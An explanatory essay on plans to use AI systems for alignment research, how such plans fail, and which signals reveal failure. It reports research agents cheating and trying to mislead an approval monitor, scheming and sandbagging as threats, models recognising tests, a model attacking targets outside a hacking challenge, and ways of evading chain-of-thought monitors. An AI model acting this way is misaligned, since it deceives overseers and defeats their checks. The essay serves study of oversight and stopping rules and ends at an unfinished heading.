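# Fallback plans and failure conditions in strategies that rely on automated alignment

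## How automated alignment plans work, and six questions about their failure

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that did not appear in its training. Alignment failures could range in severity from a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear to an agent that secretly works against the company running it. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work while humans direct or check it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has said since 2022 that it wants to work this way, and several developers now expect to use earlier AI systems to help make their most capable ones safe.

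The proposal responds to two shortages, the first of which is a shortage of competent supervision. Developers commonly align language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only as well as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and few people can find every flaw in a large codebase or a long scientific paper. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike concluded that humans will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the alignment techniques of the time would not work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

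Researchers are also in short supply. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that working out how to build superintelligence safely plausibly takes a huge amount of difficult work, that developers might need it done very fast, and that humans are slow and scarce. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computing power allows.

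These two reasons are in tension, because if people cannot check what a much more capable system does, they may not be able to check its alignment research either. The proposal therefore depends on a period in which AI systems are good enough to help with the research but still weak enough for humans to judge the results. Most of the argument is about whether that period exists and how long it lasts.

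### The loop from Agent N to Agent N+1

The clearest general description of such a plan comes from people who doubt it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, write from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They treat AI development as a series of agents, numbered by N, each more capable than the last. One turn of the loop goes like this:

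1. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1.
2. The team combines its findings into an overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1.
4. Agent N+1 joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2, and the humans hand over a larger share of the research than before.

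In step 2, "safe" means "not scheming". Bowkis and colleagues define the assessment as an estimate of the probability P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence), where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. By this definition, an agent that cheats on an isolated coding test is not scheming. The estimate has to show low risk and be calibrated, so that among many assessments that give 95%, about 95 in 100 turn out right. The assessment can be a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe), a risk report, or one experienced person's verdict.

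Bootstrapping means using each generation of AI to align the next. Agent 0, the first in the series, must not be scheming, since no earlier agent has checked it. The capability gap between successive agents must also stay small enough that Agent N can align Agent N+1. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research itself, the assessment must also estimate whether humans and AI reviewers will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. If they can't, bootstrapping fails even if Agent N+1 is honest.

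A threshold that looks strict for one agent can be rather loose for a whole programme. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessment correctly gives a 98% chance that the next agent is sound, provided all the earlier ones were. After ten turns, the chance that no schemer has entered the series is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The sketch by Bowkis and colleagues attaches no number to "good enough", so a developer who follows such a plan has to choose one or decide without one.

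The division of labour also shifts as N grows. Early on, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs, while humans choose the targets and assemble the safety assessment. Later, the agents invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and increasingly write the assessments too. Humans then read reports on the work, much as a funding body does for its grants.

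The early stage has already begun. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and saw the scores on public benchmarks. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had also contributed ideas, and the best automated method did better than the best human one in each case. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

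That comparison flatters the machines somewhat. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts; Chen and colleagues say as much and decline to call it a direct contest. More to the point, they picked these failures partly because a benchmark, and not a fallible person, decides whether a fix has worked. (The page has since acquired the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.)

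Much alignment research has no such check. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed (hard-to-supervise tasks). One example is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a far more capable system. Another is working out how much ten studies prove together when all ten may share an unnoticed assumption. Any overall safety assessment involves both tasks, even when the underlying experiments were done well. Their main worry is therefore that, even with loyal agents, the loop could produce an assessment that looks convincing and is wrong.

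### From 2022 to late 2026

The current form of the proposal dates from 2022, when Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, suggested aiming for a minimal viable product instead of a complete solution. Carlsmith still uses the phrase "alignment MVP" for AI that can safely do alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's version in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. They therefore proposed building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can, and having it help align its successors. The system could be narrow, and would need human-level skill in the relevant fields but not unrestricted internet access.

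This approach assumes, as Leike and his co-authors stated openly, that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". If so, humans can move from doing the research to reviewing it and lose little. The two sides differ mainly on this premise, which Bowkis and colleagues reject for hard-to-supervise tasks. Leike and his co-authors acknowledged that AI help with evaluation could amplify subtle flaws in the assistant. They also acknowledged that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

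In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to pursue this approach. The team was to receive 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about the plan, describes building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. To align that first researcher, the team would train it with AI-assisted supervision, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal structure, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI's announcement addressed the possibility of failure in a footnote.

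By late 2025, OpenAI was describing its goal as an automated AI researcher rather than an automated alignment researcher. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports on a livestream in which OpenAI's chief executive spoke of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the March 2028 target as a fully autonomous system able to run its own research projects. OpenAI's current position is that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. That is true, but capabilities research usually has a quick and reliable measure of success and alignment research often does not, so there is some reason to expect the same tool to speed up capabilities research first.

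OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that by its own measurements the company had reached the intern goal, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research organisation was by then using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The company restated the March 2028 target but now described a researcher that works under human supervision, a less sweeping promise than that of 2025. It also conceded that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. In an essay published the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the view that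 no laboratory has made alignment and monitoring reliable enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI同日发布两份文件*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and poorly at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%). Despite this automation, the company recorded 77% more human working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January.

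These fast gains are evidence against the assumption that automated research is decades away, but they are weaker evidence about alignment. In the September analysis, OpenAI computed success rates only for tasks whose outcome it could establish, which almost automatically excludes the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also highlights a finding from the November update that agents still struggle with research judgement, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

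### Six questions for a failure clause

A plan with a deadline, an unproven premise and a loop that uses its own output as input should include a failure clause, which sets out what happens if the plan goes wrong. A complete failure clause answers six questions: what counts as failure, what signal shows it, what level of that signal is decisive, what action follows, who decides, and who is told.

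A stopping condition is an observable situation, specified in advance, in which the developer will stop or pause a stated activity. A fallback is what the developer has prepared to do if the plan fails, which can be more than stopping. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) mention in passing, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that the Alignment Research Center, a research group led by Paul Christiano, is working on a theoretical approach to alignment in case today's methods fail completely. This is a fallback method, but it doesn't include a condition for when a developer should switch to it.

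Suppose a company writes, "We will stop if our system proves unsafe." This commitment names a failure and a response, but it doesn't specify what to measure or what result would count as unsafe. Two honest managers could therefore look at the same test results and disagree about whether to stop. The commitment also leaves open which manager would prevail and whether anyone outside the company would find out.

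Clinical trials offer an example of a fuller answer. A trial gives some patients a new treatment and others a standard one or a placebo, and results may accumulate over years. ACRP's *Stopping Rules*, a glossary entry from a professional association for clinical research, describes a stopping rule as a statistical criterion that indicates, when the accumulating data meet it, that the trial can or should stop early. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) sets out how the American drug regulator thinks trial sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, should organise the decision. It is non-binding draft guidance, and Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes that it has not yet taken effect. Data monitoring committees themselves have existed since the early 1960s.

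| Question | Answer in a drug trial |
|---|---|
| What counts as failure? | Harm: the drug credibly raises the risk of a serious outcome. Futility: the trial no longer has a reasonable chance of showing that the drug works. |
| What signal shows it? | Interim results comparing patients on the drug with the control group. Often only the monitoring committee sees them. |
| What level is decisive? | Statistical criteria written into a monitoring plan before the first interim analysis, ideally before the first patient enrols. |
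| What action follows? | The trial stops, or continues in altered form: a lower dose, tighter rules on who may take part, one treatment group fewer. |
| Who decides? | An independent committee recommends; the sponsor decides. |
| Who hears of it? | The regulator, by law, if the sponsor ends the trial over safety. Participants, through a revised consent form, if new risks come to light. |

Some of the reasoning behind these answers also applies to AI plans. The FDA wants the committee's procedures written down early so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. It generally requires less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. Committee members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor apart from their fee, and people with known strong views about the treatment are usually a poor choice. Designers who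 can foresee a particular harm should plan to monitor for it specifically, as a large trial of hormone replacement therapy did for a rise in breast cancer. One weakness of the arrangement is that the sponsor still makes the final decision.

An alignment programme cannot simply copy the table, because developers have no measure of scheming comparable to a trial's outcomes. A trial has a control group and an outcome that doctors can count, and if the committee misses a problem, the patients' later results will probably show it. Developers cannot safely put a suspect system where it could do serious damage and count how often it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests or probes of the model's internals. An over-optimistic assessment may also lead to deployment before any later result corrects it. The lack of a direct measure also means that "harm" and "futility"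 do not cover everything that can go wrong: the agents might sabotage the research, the research might find no solution, or it might contain an error that neither humans nor AI reviewers notice, in which case the data will look like success.

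## Deciding what counts as failure

Bowkis and colleagues list these same three outcomes. The developer knows it has failed if the research finds no solution, but thinks it has succeeded if the research contains an undetected systematic error. They don't say what the developer would know in the case of sabotage, since their argument concerns agents that are not scheming.

A failure clause that begins "if our alignment work fails" takes effect only when somebody discovers the failure. Two more kinds of failure belong on the list. Alignment research might speed up less than capabilities research, which some proponents of automation also worry about, or a developer might never put its AI labour into alignment.

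### No solution

A search for an alignment solution that finds nothing has no obvious point of failure. Researchers can always try another idea, and they can say "we have not solved it yet" for years without anyone having to act. Drug trials deal with this problem by setting a criterion for futility in advance. An alignment programme could similarly set a budget, such as nine months or a stated amount of computing power, and count it as a failure if there is no acceptable safety assessment when the budget runs out.

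Attempts to repair a known failure can also hide it. In an appendix to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes a worry he calls "detection but not cure". Suppose a tool for reading a model's internal workings shows that the model is lying, and nobody knows how to make it honest. The team adjusts the training until the tool no longer detects lying. This may have removed the lying, or taught the model to lie in a way the tool can't detect. Carlsmith doesn't think such repairs always hide the problem, and he points out that training a model against the tool's output is very different from using the tool only to check the result. A clause can account for this by requiring the developer to report failed attempts too, since a pass on the fortieth version is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

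### Undetected error

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways an undetected error can enter an assessment. First, a single piece of research can be wrong. For example, a team might conclude that a model has become less deceptive because its deception score fell, when the model had only learned to recognise the test. Second, every piece can be right, within its stated uncertainty, but someone can make a mistake when combining them. In both cases the assessment is reassuring, so the developer has no reason to consult its failure clause.

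Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Even a physicist's sincere promise in 1870 to change course if the aether turned out not to exist would have had no effect for decades.

Chen and colleagues also point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark, because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Automated researchers then have no score to improve for these failures, and the developer sees good results on everything it does measure.

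### Sabotage

If a developer fails to catch sabotage, the result is the same as after an honest mistake: the developer has a convincing assessment of an unsafe system. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect sabotage to be harder to catch than a mistake, and more harmful if missed. A saboteur can aim to stay undetected long after a task is over, and it is trying to damage the safety work in particular. Physics and biology have a good record of telling sound research from unsound, but they built that record without facing much deliberate sabotage.

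Scheming agents could also deliberately do worse research than they are capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the work except that it was mediocre. The developer would realize that it had no solution, but would wrongly conclude that the problem was too hard for its agents. Its natural next step would be to build a more capable agent, which might be the worst option available.

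Chen and colleagues scanned the records of 1,601 attempts at a training method and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This is much milder misconduct than scheming, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to escape detection. The 2.4% also includes only the cheating that a monitor caught, so if it fell to 1% with the next generation of agents, the developer couldn't tell from that number alone whether they had become more honest or better at hiding.

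### Too slow, or never tried

Suppose human researchers would need a year to build the next agent and a year to make it safe, doing both at the same time. Automation then speeds up capabilities work fivefold and alignment work twofold. The new agent is ready in about ten weeks, when the alignment team has done only about 40% of its work, even though nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything. A failure condition that mentions only progress in alignment would miss this, because the failure depends on how fast alignment work moves relative to capabilities work.

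Chen and colleagues expect something similar. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Harder failures may show up only after an agent has worked for days, so testing one idea would take many long runs. Alignment would then keep improving, but more slowly than capability. But alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, as Carlsmith observes, so a shortage of chips could hold capabilities research back more.

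A developer will notice the gap only if it measures both speeds well, and the available measurements are poor. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic drew on a survey of how its staff use its models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. Progress in alignment is even harder to measure because it has no agreed unit.

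Michael Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, doubts that companies will use AI for alignment research on the necessary scale. He argues that AI companies already employ plenty of human researchers and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. If it made sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it would make sense to put most of the humans there too. He expects competition to keep alignment's share small, because the leading company will be at most a few months ahead and will still feel unable to spare the effort.

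Companies could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities as the danger gets closer. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were already behaving more cautiously. His comparison is decent evidence about the share of AI labour that will go to alignment, but the total amount of work may matter more. A company that keeps 5% of its effort on alignment will get far more alignment work done once its workers are fast and numerous AI systems. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly alignment becomes harder as capability grows, which nobody knows.

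A shortfall in computing power for alignment research is the simplest of these failures to observe. A company knows how its computing power is used, and it can set a numerical target, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it promised 20% to its Superalignment team. However, the managers who can see a shortfall are usually the ones who decided on it, and outsiders can't see it unless the company publishes figures. A failure condition based on computing power therefore has to specify who else can see the usage records.

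### Carlsmith's taxonomy

Carlsmith divides up much of the same ground by cause. He starts from the alignment MVP, his safe expert-level AI researcher, and considers how a developer could fail with one or without one. Simplified a little, his branches are:

- The developer gets an alignment MVP, and it is not enough.
  - No amount of research at that level would solve the problem.
  - The research would have solved it, but the developer did too little, for lack of time, computing power, staff, money or attention from its leaders.
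- The developer never gets an alignment MVP.
  - Its AI systems are not capable enough.
  - They are capable enough, but they are scheming.
  - They are capable and not scheming, but the developer lacks the training data, or has not put in the task-specific engineering, to get such good work out of them.
  - They are capable and not scheming, but the developer cannot evaluate their research well enough.

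Real failures can combine several of these, and some would look alike to the developer. A developer that reaches its deadline without an acceptable assessment may have started too late, or it may be facing a problem that automated alignment research can't solve. In the second case, extra time for the same programme won't help, and the two options Carlsmith sees are never to build superintelligence or to find a way to enhance human researchers, for instance by running detailed emulations of human brains on computers. A clause can take effect before anyone knows the cause of the failure, but the right fallback depends on that cause.

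Failures of evaluation include sycophancy, where the AI's work plays to its reviewers' biases and they wrongly approve it, and what Carlsmith calls cluelessness, where they can't tell what to think of it. Cluelessness is much safer because the developer knows about it. Reviewers can say that they are unable to judge the work, and a clause in the plan can count that answer as a failure. Under time pressure, however, a developer might ask another AI for a verdict instead, and could then easily end up wrongly approving the work.

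### Which failures a visible trigger covers

| Failure | What the developer sees | Does it know? | Does a fallback set off by visible failure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents sabotage the research | A convincing assessment, or disappointing progress | Only if it catches them | No, if the sabotage succeeds |
| No solution | Assessments that never reach the required level | Yes | Yes, given a deadline or budget |
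| Undetected systematic error | A convincing assessment | No | No |
| Alignment research is too slow | Progress in alignment, and faster progress in capabilities | Yes, if it measures both | Yes |
| AI labour never goes to alignment | Its own records of computing power | Yes | Yes, if someone besides the responsible managers can invoke it |

A fallback triggered only by visible failure helps when the research finds no solution, when it runs too slowly, and when the developer never funds it. It doesn't help with successful sabotage or undetected error, because the developer then deploys an unsafe system believing it is safe. To cover those cases, the fallback needs a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone discovering the failure, such as a rule that work stops when human reviewers can no longer judge the research behind an assessment.

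### A method that works and has no explanation

The line between known and hidden failure is less clear than a table makes it look. For example, a method might get a model through every alignment benchmark even though nobody can say why it works.

In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In around 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The scores came from Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour. Even if the agent had reached 100%, researchers might not have been able to say what the examples had changed in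 the model.

That is arguably a success, since people rely on track records without having a theory behind them. Carlsmith says he can be quite sure from the past behaviour of a man he knows that the man won't stab him, even if he has never handed the man a knife. But Chen and colleagues describe their evaluations as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. In the Opus experiment, the agent was also working directly towards better Petri results, which made Petri a less independent test than in their main experiments, where nobody used it to pick the winning method. Without an explanation of why the method works, the developer doesn't know what kind of change in a model would stop it from working, and the next agent in the series will differ in many ways.

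Whether the method has succeeded depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that the method reduces ten measured failures in this model, it has succeeded. But the benchmarks don't establish that Agent N+1 is not scheming, so a developer who claims this may have made an error it hasn't detected. The developer does know, however, that it can't explain why the method works. Its plan could therefore include a clause that an unexplained method does not count as a solution for a more capable model, however high its scores. The developer would then treat the missing explanation as a known failure instead of risking a hidden one.

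Requiring an explanation would cause false alarms, because few methods in current machine learning come with one that would satisfy a sceptic, and a clause that every new model breaches on its first day won't last long. A milder clause would accept a prediction instead. Before the test, the developer would write down how well the method will do on a benchmark that nobody has used yet, or on a larger model, and a clear miss would count as failure. Chen and colleagues tested their selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held up, but those models were still small compared with the systems that worry people.

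### Ten handovers

The risk of a hidden error compounds over a series of agents, as does the risk of letting in a schemer. Suppose each handover, the point at which an assessment clears Agent N+1 to join the workforce, has a 5% chance of containing an undetected error. Over ten handovers, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To keep the total down to 5%, the developer would have to cut the risk at each handover to about 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate. Some errors would also do no harm, because an agent can be safe even if its assessment was badly reasoned.

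*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models a similar chain, in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. It also multiplies the chances of success at each step. Using fewer steps doesn't necessarily improve the overall chance of success, because each step then has to bridge a larger gap in capability. In the model, several small steps can do much better than one large one, and the best number of steps grows with the total gap. However, a single step tends to be best, though still unlikely to succeed, on tasks where the overseen AI has the advantage even against an overseer of equal general ability.

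The 40% figure assumes that errors at different handovers are independent, and they probably aren't. Successive agents may share training data and methods, human reviewers share biases, and whole lines of research rest on the same assumptions. Suppose all ten handovers depend on one theory that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and on nothing else. Then all ten are sound or all ten are flawed, so the chance of at least one error is 5%. If instead each handover had a 5% chance of error but no two errors ever occurred in the same series, the chance would be 50%. A shared assumption therefore makes a series with no errors more likely, but if the assumption is wrong, there is no sound handover that might expose it.

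Dependence is more obviously harmful within a single handover. Take again the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues worry may share an assumption, and suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a schemer. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same framework for understanding how agents behave, and that there is a 5% chance that the framework is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance that all ten miss the schemer is then about 5%, roughly half a million times higher than a developer would estimate if it overlooked the shared framework.

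The rate may also change from one handover to the next. Engels and colleagues warn that dependencies between steps could compound errors or reduce them. A more capable agent might find the flaw in an earlier assessment, but an unsound Agent 4 would help assess Agent 5, so one error could make the next more likely. The pattern can also change suddenly and without warning, even after nine sound handovers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a new agent acquires an ability that many earlier papers had assumed it would lack, all of those papers fail together.

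## Noticing failure: the available signals and how far each can be trusted

A signal helps a developer only if safe and unsafe systems tend to produce different results. If 99% of safe models and 90% of schemers pass a test, a safe model is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a schemer, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety. The pass rate for schemers is the hard one to measure, because nobody has known schemers as capable as Agent N+1 to test. Developers have to estimate it from weaker models, flaws they have planted themselves, and argument.

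### Hidden benchmarks and audits

Chen and colleagues went to some trouble to stop their agents from gaming the tests, so their experiment shows what benchmarks can do under fairly good conditions. For each of the ten alignment failures, the agents tried to raise a small model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The evaluation software worked out how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each one:

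closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The software combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60%. The software also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

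The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely. Chen and colleagues report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. The top methods beat the untrained model on every hidden benchmark, which is a real result but a modest standard for safety, since most of the sycophancy gap remained.

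A hidden benchmark is no longer fully independent once someone uses it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used theirs to pick one method per failure from the leading candidates, so Petri, the simulated audit, served as the independent test of those choices. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. When agents worked against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. In a separate week-long run, two teams of 12 agents reduced all ten failures at once in open models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, but those agents were working directly to improve the Petri scores.

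The 28 human researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven failures, however, the agents had little to overtake, because no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. This suggests that agents may not need people to propose fixes for failures that already have benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether they need people to check those fixes.

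Most of the 39 confirmed cheats were the repeated submissions described earlier. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the monitor that approved proposals (some cheats fell into more than one category). Only one cheat, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor that found the cheats could read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The agents were very open there, and one planned to present a banned idea as "a generic pressure pattern if I diversify the phrasings enough". That plan would have been harder to recognize without access to the agent's reasoning.

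Chen and colleagues name three ways this kind of automated work could fail, and all three would weaken the benchmark signal. Two are the missing benchmarks and slow tests already discussed. The third is that an automated researcher more focused on its score could tamper with the scoring, overfit the hidden data or report only its best runs.

The revised paper does not explain why its title dropped "Reliably" and added "Well-Characterized", but other edits suggest a reason. The first version claimed that an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works and that the methods preserve general capability. The revision refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and says the methods "largely" preserve general capability. The claim of objectivity was too strong for the experiment, because a language model grades the answers on some of the benchmarks. The new title also fits the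 abstract better, since even the first version of the abstract limited its conclusion to well-characterised failures.

Even with better benchmarks, developers would still need to argue for what the results show. The essay *Automation collapse* considers a plan in which AI agents invent safety methods and people judge them by familiar experiments. The agents, their research environment and the experiments then amount to one large alignment method, and somebody has to explain why the experiments would catch an unsafe result. A method written by humans needs the same explanation. The essay does not conclude that developers should avoid automation, which may still be much faster.

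It also warns of false alarms. An agent looking for misbehaviour could try paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one makes the model misbehave, then present the result as likely in normal use. A failure clause triggered by every such finding would stop work for poor reasons.

### Models that recognise the test

Benchmark and audit results carry over to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in testing. Models increasingly mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the most capable model the company had broadly released by September, gives figures from two different settings.

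In the first, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the second, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for strategic deception, put Astra through six artificial scenarios. Astra showed test awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. An older model, GPT-5.5, had reached 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

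The gap between 9.6% and 50.6% suggests that realistic tests help. OpenAI checked the realism of its replays by showing a judge model the original and the replay and asking which was real. The judge picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This is decent evidence that test recognition does not explain the whole improvement, but excluding tasks works only when the model writes down its suspicion. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

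Test recognition also makes bad results harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge, such as trying to insert harmful code into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and some of its reasons were correct. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, these results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But the institute also notes that models from other companies have described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds, so a developer can't dismiss the attacks just because Astra suspected a simulation.

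A developer can at least avoid making evaluation awareness worse. In an experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being evaluated. Otherwise, selecting for better audit scores could have favoured models that had become better at spotting audits.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers know that models recognize tests, and know about much of the cheating by research agents, because they can read chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist calls monitoring these chains the company's primary bet for checking whether alignment holds up in new situations (Pachocki, 2026). The idea is that if training grades only the result of the reasoning, and not the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its chain of thought.

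OpenAI has quickly become less optimistic about this signal. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) described reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) already listed reasons to expect monitorability to decline. Penalties for long answers could compress the reasoning, other stages of training could put accidental pressure on it, and larger models could come to rely on it less. In March 2026 OpenAI was still optimistic, publishing *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September it reported that Astra controls its chain of thought significantly better than Sol, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

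OpenAI describes the overall change as a substantial decrease in monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning contains incriminating information less often than that of earlier models. In one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. When told to underperform, it could do so in ways that monitors built to catch sandbagging missed. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

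Pachocki's conclusion is that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
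- Models have become much more capable without writing their reasoning down.

He doesn't think these problems are insurmountable, and hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity. The worst findings about Astra also come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It released the model, citing better results on its alignment tests.

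The losses are a particular problem for automated alignment research, though. A monitor with access only to actions can still flag a deleted database, but without the written reasoning it can't easily distinguish deliberately poor safety research from an honest failure. OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would soon leave it much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

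A developer can measure the decline before anything goes wrong by setting up tasks in which a model misbehaves, showing a monitor only the model's reasoning, and counting how many cases the monitor catches. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the European Union's code of practice such a report becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

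### Research questions with a known answer

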